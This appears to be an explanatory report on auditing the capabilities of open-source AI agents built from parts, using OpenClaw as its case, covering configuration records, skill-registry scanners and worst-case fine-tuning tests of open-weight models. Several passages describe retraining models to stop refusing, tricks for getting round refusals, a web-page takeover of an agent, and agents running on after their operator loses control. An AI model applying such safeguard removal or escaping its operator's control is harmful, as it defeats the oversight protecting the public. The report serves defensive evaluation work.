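# Auditing the capabilities of autonomous agents built from decentralised open-source code

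## What these agents are and what pre-release evaluation takes for granted

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Some agents come complete from one company. Users assemble many others from public parts, combining a model from one organisation, a program from another to run it, and add-ons that strangers have uploaded to public sites. Auditing such an agent's capabilities means finding out, independently of the people who made or sell its parts, what the assembled system can do, and above all whether it could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks.

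AI companies already have a procedure for evaluating the capabilities of their own models, but they designed it for a finished product that nobody outside the company has used yet. An agent that a user assembles from public code is unfinished and already released, which causes most of the difficulty in auditing it. OpenClaw, the most widely used open-source agent of 2026, illustrates the problem.

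### One OpenClaw installation

OpenClaw is a free program that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In its August 2026 post announcing version 2.0, the OpenClaw team describes a modest use in which the agent watches a parent's inbox for emails from school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due or an activity needs preparation.

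A language model does the planning in this installation. New users of version 2.0 can start with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription they already have, a paid API key, or a model stored on their own machine. Suppose the parent has a Claude subscription. Anthropic trained Claude and runs it on remote servers. The model takes in text and produces text, which can include a request to use a tool, but it cannot open an inbox by itself.

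OpenClaw is a harness, the software around the model that builds the text the model reads, carries out its tool requests and determines when to retry or stop. Many writers call this a scaffold. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the component that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory added to it. Here, "harness" covers both. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw alone had 933 contributors, of whom 569 had never contributed before.

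A skill is an installable package of instructions, and sometimes code, for a kind of task, such as searching a mailbox. The parent might download one from ClawHub, the project's public registry, which held more than 40,000 skills by April 2026 according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that classifies agent platforms. Anyone could have written the skill, and the OpenClaw developers advise users in their documentation to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them first. Unlike an ordinary app, a skill is not opened by the user. Goldman (2026) explained in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that the agent selects skills and chains them together, so a small mistake in permissions can grow into a large one.

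The parent supplies everything else, usually without thinking of it as authorship: the computer, the accounts and passwords, and the rules about what the agent may do unasked. In the March 2026 version of OpenClaw that Li and colleagues examined, tools ran with all the privileges of the user's account. The harness could ask for confirmation before it ran a command or deleted a file, but users could choose to always allow a type of action, and the paper cites a Microsoft assessment that found most users did. OpenClaw also keeps plain-text files of personality and memory, and loads them into the model's input when it starts. After three months of use, the agent is therefore working from different text than on the first day, even if the parent has changed nothing.

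One specific combination of model, harness, skills, tools, settings and permissions, each in a particular version, is a configuration.

Now the parent types a question about Friday's school trip. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the technical documentation, describes what happens next. The harness matches the message to a session. It assembles the context from a base prompt, the text of the skills, background files and any special settings for the run, and sends all this to the model. If the model requests a tool, for example to search the inbox, the harness checks that the request has the right form, runs the search and returns the result to the model, which may then request another tool. When the model produces a final answer, the harness delivers it and saves the transcript.

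The harness can turn a failed task into a success, or the reverse, in several ways. If the model writes out a tool request as ordinary text, which would normally do nothing, the harness can ask the model to resend it in the proper format. If a response hits its length limit halfway through a request, the harness can retry from the results it has already recorded. In some failures it can switch to a fallback model that the user has configured, so models from two companies may have worked on one task. Plug-ins can change the choice of model, add text to the prompt or block a tool request. A success rate therefore describes the whole configuration, not the model alone. However, Reid and colleagues point out that no harness can make a competent agent out of a model that lacks the underlying ability, and they credit much of the recent progress to companies that train models directly on multi-step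 planning and tool use.

### From weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had earlier founded a PDF software company, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 24 November. According to Li and colleagues, the first version ran only on a Mac, took instructions over WhatsApp and used Claude as its model. Its early name, Clawdbot, was a play on Claude. In late January 2026 Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and then, within days, OpenClaw. The change to OpenClaw came with support for other companies' models and the opening of ClawHub.

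OpenClaw grew very fast. On GitHub, where its developers keep the code, it had 117,532 stars by 30 January. By 17 April it had 359,370 stars and 73,120 forks. Forks matter more to an auditor than stars, which are only users' bookmarks, because each fork is a copy of the code under someone else's control, although many are surely idle.

It is much less clear how many people use OpenClaw. Li and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly users in late April. In mid-2026 the OpenClaw foundation claimed 4.5 million new installations every week, without explaining how it counted. These figures are hard to reconcile unless use rose steeply over the summer or a large share of installations are duplicates or short-lived. Businesses seem to have held back. According to *OpenClaw Enterprise*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, the foundation concedes that few organisations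 run persistent agents and that many IT departments ban them. Even by a cautious estimate, there are far too many installations to examine one by one.

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Steinberger. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the software would move to a foundation and stay open source with OpenAI's support. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* quotes Steinberger as writing in his announcement that keeping the project open had always been important to him. The foundation now exists as an American non-profit with paid staff. Its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan, and it has convened working councils on several subjects, including evaluation. The foundation says that Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones,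 and that he also leads a team inside OpenAI that works on the software.

OpenClaw has a maintainer who decides what enters the public code. The maintainer has no control over copies, though, because the MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the code without asking.

### How a standard pre-release evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it is set up to perform as well as it can. When a company's staff or outside evaluators test a powerful new model before release, they usually start with a threat model, a specific account of who might use the system to do harm, what harm they might do, and by what steps. A threat model for cyber attacks might describe a person with little training who uses the model to break into a mid-sized company's network and steal its data. The evaluators then work out which abilities the model would need for the attack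 to succeed, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it and moving from one machine to the next unnoticed.

Evaluators cannot let the model attack a real company, so they build tasks that require the same abilities and that they can score. A typical task uses a simulated network with a secret file on its innermost machine.

The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out the system's full ability. They rewrite the instructions, supply better tools, allow more time and more attempts, and may train the model further or use a version that does not refuse harmful requests. They do this because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that steals the file has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given poor tools. A low score is therefore reassuring only to the extent that competent evaluators tried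 hard to raise it.

The score is usually a success rate over repeated runs, and the risk it implies depends on how many tries an attacker would get. If a model succeeds in a single attempt with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% success rate per attempt, an attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

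The evaluators then compare the result with a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised, or a regulator requires, extra safeguards or a halt to the release. Thresholds tend to refer to harm in the world, such as substantial help to an unskilled attacker, while the scores come from artificial tasks, so someone has to judge what the scores imply about real harm. A careful evaluator also leaves a margin for later improvements in tools and prompting. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model as it is, release it with safeguards such as filters and monitoring, restrict it to selected customers, or hold it back.

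All of this concerns capability, which is what a system can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary conditions. An agent that could delete every file on a computer but practically never does so unless asked has the capability and a low propensity. Both matter to the computer's owner. For misuse, capability is the safer thing to measure in an open agent, because whoever sets it up can rewrite its instructions or swap the model for one that refuses less, and an agent that behaves well under the default settings may not do so after these changes.

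A capability audit is an independent examination of whether a claim about a system's capabilities is supported. The auditor may rerun the tests or check how somebody else ran them. People who follow OpenClaw will more often have come across security audits, which search code for exploitable flaws. In early 2026, for example, researchers disclosed a security flaw that let a malicious web page take over an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's own computer. A capability auditor would ask whether the agent could find and exploit such a flaw in someone else's software. The two kinds of audit overlap, since an attacker who takes over an agent can use its capabilities, but one is a poor substitute for the other. All five institutional assessments that Li and colleagues draw on in their account of OpenClaw are security assessments.

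### The assumptions, and how the installation breaks them

The procedure depends on a single fixed system, so that what is tested is what people will use. The parent's agent is one of an enormous number of possible configurations, and it keeps changing. The OpenClaw developers shipped 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, and then spent nearly seven weeks on version 2.0, which contained about half of all the contributions ever merged into the project. The foundation's edition for businesses goes further and makes variety a selling point. IT-Administrator reported that customers can replace the harness, the model and the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which the agent runs) with other suppliers' products or their own.

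Pre-release evaluation also requires a period before release when its results can still change the outcome. Claude had one inside Anthropic, but the assembled agent did not, because the parent downloaded the parts, connected the inbox and started using it the same evening.

The last assumption is that a single party can grant evaluators access, withhold the release and repair the faults they find. For these agents, those powers are split among different people, and nobody holds some of them. Anthropic can give testers access to Claude or close an account, but it cannot edit a skill that someone else wrote. The foundation can correct the main code but cannot make anyone install the correction, including the owners of some 73,000 forks. A skill's author may fix it or may have abandoned it months ago. The parent, who would be the last person in the chain to learn of a reason to switch an agent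 off, can do so for only one agent.

### Three degrees of decentralisation

How much of the standard procedure an auditor can still use depends on who controls the agent's parts, above all the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work).

In the first degree, an open harness calls a closed model, as in the parent's installation. Many of the assumptions behind pre-release evaluation still hold here, but only for the model. Its developer can test it before release, give auditors special access, watch how customers use it, and withdraw it. But the developer may have tested it with a quite different harness and different tools, so the results apply only partly to OpenClaw. If the developer cuts off a user, that user can connect the same installation to another company's model.

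In the second degree, an open harness runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. For example, the OpenClaw foundation describes how one command in Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's open Nemotron models, so that the whole agent can run on the user's own hardware. The publisher can still test the weights before releasing them, but cannot recall them afterwards, even if it issues a better version. An auditor can download the weights without anyone's permission, keep an exact copy and retrain it as part of elicitation, which is more than most closed developers allow. Anyone else can alter the weights too, and the original publisher never tested the derivative models that result. Some users rent the model from an inference host, a company that runs it on its own servers and sells access. The host can refuse them service, but this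 control is absent when the model runs on a home computer.

The third degree covers agents whose weights have no single publisher, or which have no operator. Several people might blend models that others had already altered, or train one jointly on pooled computers, so that no one person could have prevented its release. An agent might also keep running on rented servers after the person who set it up has lost control of it or abandoned it. An agent may have only one of these problems. If its weights have no single publisher, it may still have an operator who can turn it off, and if it has been abandoned, it may depend on a closed model whose developer can shut it off. Where both publisher and operator are missing, none of the assumptions holds, and an auditor may only be able to observe the agent from outside, unless someone obtains a copy to test.

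Little published work addresses this last degree. Reid and colleagues come closest with their "open environments", where persistent agents operate over public infrastructure under no central authority. But they focus on how agents interact, and they assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents.

An installation can also move between degrees of decentralisation without looking any different to its user. If the parent cancels the Claude subscription and switches OpenClaw to a model on the family computer, the inbox, skills and Telegram messages stay the same, but no company can withdraw the model any longer.

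## Recording an agent's parts, versions and controllers

An audit begins with a written record of exactly what the auditor is testing, because a test of the parent's agent running on Claude may reveal little about the same agent running on a home model. Suppose an auditor reports that "OpenClaw" stole the secret file from a simulated network in three attempts out of ten. OpenClaw is only the harness, so nobody could repeat the test from that report, and the owner of another installation could not tell whether the result applied to theirs.

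### What goes into the record

The first entry is the model's weights. A name is not enough to identify them, because publishers sometimes update a model without renaming it and anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. The auditor therefore records a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, so two people whose hashes match can be confident that they have the same file. Without the hash, an auditor may test the publisher's original while users run a copy that somebody has retrained to refuse less.

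The compression level matters because people who run models at home often shrink them by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for most home computers, but only about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding loses information and can reduce the model's ability. An auditor who tests the full-size model may therefore overstate what a home user's agent can do, and one who tests the compressed version may understate what someone with better hardware could do with the model. If the model runs on an inference host, the record names the host and the date, since two hosts can get different results from nominally the same model.

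For the harness, the auditor needs the commit, an identifier for one exact state of the code, and not just a version number. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of OpenClaw and its skills, counted 16,832 commits to the main repository in May 2026 alone, more than 500 a day. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 30 other projects of the same type, including one for Android phones and several for tiny, cheap circuit boards. These projects differ in how they handle memory, isolation and extensions. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so without the commit, nobody can tell whether a change in score came from the model or from the software around it.

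Prompts are the standing instructions that the harness gives the model, including OpenClaw's personality files. If the record omits them, a second auditor cannot tell whether the agent failed a task because it lacked the ability or because its instructions ruled it out.

The record of each skill needs a version, a hash and a full copy of its files, because a link can stop working. The public repository that held ClawHub's skill files went offline between March and June 2026, during Xiong and Zhang's study, and after that they had only the copy they had made on 20 March.

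A tool server is a program, often on somebody else's computer, that offers tools to an agent through a standard connection such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains that recording the server as an installed package is not enough, because the model reads the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, and these affect what it plans to do. The operator of a remote server can rewrite a description without changing anything on the user's machine, so the auditor should save the descriptions as they were on the day of the test.

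Stored memory causes a similar problem, because it may contain notes on how the agent solved a related task, or mistaken notes that mislead it. An auditor who starts the agent with an empty memory is testing a different configuration from the one in use.

The remaining fields record limits on the agent. Permissions determine whether an instruction has any effect, and Xiong and Zhang point out that identical skill text can carry different powers on different installations. If the record omits permissions, a blocked tool may look like a lack of ability. With open network access, an agent can download a hacking program or look up a published solution, which it cannot do in a sealed sandbox. Budget covers the number of attempts, the time, and the tokens (the word fragments that a model processes and that hosts charge for). Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, so a statement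 that the agent "succeeded" means little without the number of tries.

### A filled-in record

The record below describes the parent's agent after the switch to a model run at home. The entries are invented, and the hashes are shortened. The third and fourth columns add who controls each part and what the auditor can obtain.

| Part | Entry | Who controls it | What the auditor can get |
|---|---|---|---|
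| Weights | Nemotron model, 30 billion parameters; original file 9c41… | Nvidia published them; the parent controls this copy | The full file, to run or retrain |
| Compression | 4 bits; compressed file e07b… | A volunteer who uploaded the small version | The same file, or a fresh compression for comparison |
| Inference host | None; runs on the family computer | The parent | A similar computer |
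| Harness | OpenClaw 2.0, commit 4be2…, no local changes | The foundation; the parent chooses when to update | All the code |
| Prompts | Default prompt, plus a personality file, 71fa… | The foundation and the parent | The default freely; the personality file with consent |
| Skills | Mailbox search 1.3.0, d218…; homework reminders 0.9.2, 05cc… | Two authors on ClawHub | The full text, which the auditor copies |
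| Tool server | School calendar; descriptions saved 5 October 2026 | The company that runs the calendar | The descriptions and responses, but not the server's code |
| Stored memory | Files as of 5 October 2026, b3e9… | The parent; the agent adds to them | A copy with consent, or an invented substitute |
| Permissions | The parent's full account; asks before deleting files | The parent | The settings, with consent |
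| Network access | Open at home; simulated network only in the test | The parent at home; the auditor in the test | Full control in the test |
| Budget | Ten attempts; two hours and 2 million tokens for each | The auditor | Full control in the test |

If the parent switched back to Claude, the first three rows would contain only a model name, the date of the test and Anthropic as the host. The auditor could send requests to the model but could not compute a hash of its weights, because Anthropic keeps them private. The auditor would need an agreement with Anthropic for deeper access, such as access to a version that does not refuse harmful requests.

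The network row has two entries because the test network deliberately differs from the home network, and a reader needs to know the difference to judge how far the result applies outside the test.

### Bills of materials and their gaps

Software companies already keep a related kind of record called a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to parts lists in manufacturing. SBOMs are mainly useful for security. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used code library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that library. The two most common formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation oversees, and CycloneDX, which comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

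An ordinary SBOM would describe the OpenClaw code well, including the libraries it depends on. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that the American cybersecurity agency wrote with partners from thirteen other countries, an SBOM should give each component's name, version, hash and licence, but its author may exclude files that are not code. Skills, prompts and memory are mostly text, so an SBOM could follow the guidance and still omit most of what distinguishes one OpenClaw installation from another. The guidance does have a rule worth borrowing, which is that the author should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. Claude's hash, for example, would be withheld.

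Bills of materials for AI go further. Version 3.0 of SPDX has fields for models and datasets, although Pepe and D'Amici (2026), in *AIGen*, found few tools that fill them in automatically, and built one. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements. It covers the model's hash, the earlier models it descends from, how its producers trained it, and how data flows between the system's components and outside services. An auditor could copy several rows of the record from a document with these elements. But the list has no separate element for skills, stored memory or a test budget. The group considered adding the system's level of autonomy and acknowledged that it mattered, but left it out for now.

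Several projects are trying to fill these gaps:

- *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an agent bill of materials that covers prompts, a hash of the initial memory, and the version, hash and permissions of each tool server. Its comparison with CycloneDX shows no equivalent field for the memory hash.
- *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a bill of materials for skills, including OpenClaw's, with their content hashes, dependencies and declared permissions.
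- *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) concentrates on authority, meaning the tools an agent may call, the data and credentials it can reach, and the points where a person must approve. It refers to existing SBOMs for the rest.
- OWASP has a project for an agent inventory, but the specification in OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* is still marked as work in progress.

CycloneDX 2.0 is the most ambitious plan. According to OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, it will record what an agent may do separately from what somebody has observed it doing, and will name who made each claim. One file could then hold both an auditor's findings and a supplier's claims, even where they disagree. This would suit capability audits very well, but the description comes from the standard's promoters. The standard is due only this autumn, with formal approval expected in December, and tools that fill in the new fields may take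 longer.

These proposals are mostly meant for security. A capability auditor must also record the number of attempts, the time and tokens allowed, and how the agent's capabilities were elicited, so that others can repeat the test. For now, it is probably most practical to generate a standard SBOM for the code and keep the other fields in a separate file with its own hash and date.

### What companies disclose about their agents

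The record might be easier to complete when a company sells the whole agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to document 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, with 45 fields for each, including the underlying model, tools, approval rules, emergency stops and safety testing. Seven of the researchers filled in the fields from public documents, and at least one other person reviewed each entry.

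No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and the gaps were concentrated in safety. Eight fields per agent, 240 in total, covered matters such as guardrails, evaluations and outside testing, and 135 of these had no public information. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model, and a case study in the same paper lists only two as having a dedicated document. Nine agents had published capability benchmark scores, often without corresponding safety results.

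An empty field does not prove that a company failed to run a test. Staufer and colleagues looked only at public information, and they distinguish "None found" from "None", which they reserve for confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The Index stops at 31 December 2025 and does not include OpenClaw, which was then about five weeks old. Of the 30 agents it includes, 23 were fully closed.

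Control was fragmented even among these commercial products. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build agents from templates, relies on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers, who cannot inspect the model and may use the agents in ways HubSpot cannot foresee. The developers all had at most limited control over what happened when an agent used outside tools. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party bears clear responsibility, and that buyers and regulators who rely only on the model's documentation may be falsely reassured.

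The parent's agent, which handles one family's homework reminders, is a more extreme case, with at least seven parties in the control column. A researcher filling gaps in the Index could at least write to a company that sells the product, but nobody sells the parent's agent as a whole, so the auditor has to assemble the record part by part.

### What an auditor can do without permission

The public parts make up for some of this. An auditor can read OpenClaw's code and the text of every skill, run a copy as often as the budget allows, and alter it. For instance, removing one skill and repeating the test shows how much that skill contributed. The auditor can also retrain an open-weight model. None of this requires the maintainers' approval, provided the licences allow it, as OpenClaw's does. But the auditor needs consent to use the parent's own files and passwords, or must use realistic substitutes.

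Outsiders can query a closed model but cannot read its weights, and they can retrain it only if the developer offers that service. They also cannot easily confirm that this month's model is the same as last month's. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) counts silent changes by model providers among the new kinds of failure that agents bring. An auditor with a local copy of the weights can rule out such changes by recomputing their hash.

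Reading public code also has limits. Naik and colleagues rated 30 public agent projects on a scale from zero to seven, using only code and documentation. They had language models judge 40 engineering features, such as whether something stops an agent from running forever. Under their rules, no project could score above two without evidence from actual runs. One project scored two and 17 scored one. For the other 12, the judges had not seen the files they needed to decide.

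When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the models saw. This instability is more useful to know about than the scores, which deserve little weight because Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results and have yet to validate the scale. If a verdict depends this much on which files the reader saw, an auditor who relies on reading should list those files in the record.

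### The skill registry and its scanners

Skills are the hardest part of an OpenClaw installation to examine by reading because there are so many. Xiong and Zhang compared snapshots of the ClawHub registry from March, June and July 2026. They reconstructed the March snapshot from an archive and the skills' creation dates, because their June crawl had overwritten much of the original data. The number of listings grew from 33,399 to 65,175 over the 91 days between the March and June snapshots, then more slowly to 68,096 by mid-July.

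The top tenth of skills, roughly 6,500, received 46.93% of all downloads, so an auditor who read all of them would still have missed more than half of what people downloaded. 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, so few other people seem to be reading the skills, or at least few leave any trace of it.

To find out what the skills ask agents to do, Xiong and Zhang wrote twelve rules, each of which searches for signs of one power, such as running commands, using the network, reading passwords or deleting files. Of the 64,324 skills with readable text, 85.06% matched at least one rule. About 58% showed signs of running commands and 57% of using the network. A match shows only what a skill's text mentions, which may differ from what an agent does with it. A web address in the text can count as a sign of network use, and the researchers have not yet checked the rules against human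 judgement.

In the same exercise, the rules produced 153,986 matches. Only 450 came from a structured field in which the skill's author had declared the permission, and the rest came from the wording of the skills. A column for declared permissions in a bill of materials would therefore be almost blank for ClawHub, and the auditor would have to infer most permissions from the text.

ClawHub listings also carry verdicts from three automated scanners. One uses a language model, one analyses the files without running them, and the third is VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus programs. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills for which all three had a usable verdict. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446.

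The scanners look for different things, so disagreement alone does not show which one is right. Xiong and Zhang therefore had two people with software security experience label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then settle their differences by discussion. The language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that these reviewers thought needed a closer look, compared with 25% for VirusTotal and 22% for the static scanner. The static scanner raised the fewest false alarms, passing 95% of the skills the reviewers considered acceptable, compared with 85% for VirusTotal and 81% for the language-model scanner. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

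These rates come from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to their March archive. This excluded skills that were newer or had since been updated, so the rates for the whole registry could be quite different. The reviewers also flagged any skill with a definite concern that warranted human review, not just malicious ones. Still, however I read the results, a clean verdict from all three scanners is not enough to clear a skill.

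In March 2026, a fourth scanner, USC's open-source *agent-audit*, flagged 46.6% of the ClawHub skills that included scripts and 16.8% of those that did not. Skills with scripts may be riskier, or the scanner may be better at recognising suspicious code than suspicious English. The flag rates do not distinguish between these explanations, and the second would be worrying because the registry consists largely of written instructions.

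Software can do most of the clerical work on the record, such as listing an installation's files, computing their hashes, tracing dependencies and showing what has changed since the last audit. The record should also include scanner verdicts, with the scanner's name, version and date. A missing verdict should be entered as unknown, never as clean. Scanner verdicts can also help an auditor decide which skills to read first.

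These scanners, however, are mostly unsuited to a capability audit. They are designed to detect skills that might harm the person who installs them, while the auditor wants to know which skills would make an agent better at harming other people. An honest, well-written guide to a network-scanning program could correctly pass every malware check and still improve an agent's score on a hacking task. Xiong and Zhang's crude rules may be more useful for finding such skills, since they at least pick out the ones that mention the command line or the network. To learn whether any of those skills makes the agent more capable, the auditor has to run the agent with and without them.

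## Testing model weights that anyone can modify

It makes sense to test the weights before the rest of the agent, because no harness can make up for an ability that the model lacks. But when the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune the model (train it further on selected material) and may produce a version that refuses less or knows more about a dangerous subject. An auditor therefore has to estimate what modified versions could do, as well as what the published version does.

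This estimate matters more than it would for a closed model, because a publisher cannot recall the weights if the tests turn out to have missed something. Copies can also spread quickly. The Chinese company Z.AI published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. Within six weeks, its page on Hugging Face, a public site for downloading models, listed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. The page, *GLM-5.3*, also listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Some of those downloads are surely repeats, but deleting the page would not affect the copies people already have.

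### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger of a release by reporting how often the model refused harmful requests. That rate is a poor guide to what an attacker could do after retraining the model to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that a team at OpenAI ran while the company was preparing to publish its gpt-oss models. The team tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could and then measured the result. This was the first prominent test of its kind.

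They assumed a skilled team of attackers with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, able to collect specialist training material but not to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, including training with an agent's tools, such as a web browser or a command line. They did not test a third danger on OpenAI's list, AI that improves itself, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from the level of concern and doubted that a little more training would change this.

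A raw score on a biology test is hard to interpret, so OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with two kinds of baseline. The closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, in a version without refusals for the biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The open baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three of the best models that an attacker could already download. The comparison with o3 placed gpt-oss relative to the High threshold, while the open models indicated how much its release would add to what was already available.

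The extra training made a large difference in biology. One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above 20%, the researchers' rough estimate of expert performance. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training material for that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and trailed it on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser.

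Extra training improved cybersecurity performance much less. The researchers tested the models on five simulated networks and on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Extra training raised the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error and left it below o3's. None of the models, including o3, got through any simulated network without hints.

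Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing produced useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so a little more training on puzzles did not help much.

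Repeated tries could make up for some of this. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software might well be able to make that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision. The company was judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests provided some outside evidence. The researchers also admit they may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their training sets were small and contained no undiscovered flaws in real software, and their harness was basic.

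GLM-5.3 is a reason to take that admission seriously. According to Z.AI, it uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.AI had in effect carried out the further training that a worst-case test simulates, and the gain in cyber ability was far larger than the one OpenAI found. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would not have shown how much further training could improve it.

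Accounts differ on whether Z.AI intended the model's cyber capability. The company calls it "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Either way, the example shows what a major developer could do with the weights, and a small team might achieve much less.

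### Choosing which attacker to imitate

The result of a worst-case test depends on how much money and skill the evaluators assume an attacker has. Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which divides the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. The first two columns of the table below follow the framework's descriptions. The third is an inference about what an auditor would have to test to represent each tier.

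| Actor | What they can do with the weights | A test that would represent them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model unmodified, with published tricks for getting round refusals | The released version, plus altered versions already online |
| Skilled developers | Light fine-tuning and editing on one server | A cheap fine-tune that removes refusals |
| Professional teams | Full fine-tuning, and engineering of the agent around the model | Fine-tuning for the dangerous domain, with good tools |
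| Well-resourced actors | Most of what a developer could do, with similar expertise, money and computers, and private data | Further training on the scale of a developer's own |

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker falls between the last two rows. Few independent auditors could spend millions of dollars on training, so most will have to settle for one of the first three tests and say so in the report.

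A professional team can also strip out a model's safeguards once and upload the result for ordinary users to download without any special skill. A test that covers only what ordinary users can do on release day could therefore be out of date within weeks. A large model spreads somewhat more slowly. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 375 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so the parent could not run it on the family computer. But an inference host could run an altered copy and rent out access to it.

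Four tiers may still be too coarse to make tests comparable. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators describe the attacker by six attributes before they start: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This resembles registering the plan for a medical trial in advance, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. OpenAI's description covers most of these attributes but sets no time limit, and an attacker with two years could probably do more than one with two months. Describing the six attributes would take an auditor very little time, though the taxonomy is still unproven in practice.

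A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, however carefully the evaluators define the attacker. Tse and colleagues write that tests which modify the weights give a tighter "upper bound" on the worst case than ordinary testing does. The term "upper bound" seems too strong, because somebody with better data or a better method may succeed where the evaluators failed. An auditor should describe the result as what a particular effort achieved, and state how large that effort was.

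### What a release adds to what is already available

If a worst-case test finds a worrying ability, the danger of publishing the weights also depends on what attackers already have. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk if the developer publishes the model and the risk if it does not, with every other model, search engine and textbook available in both cases. If a new model can do only what a free one already can, withholding it protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. Some of those benefits are defensive. For example, Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after guardrails had prevented leading American models from helping.

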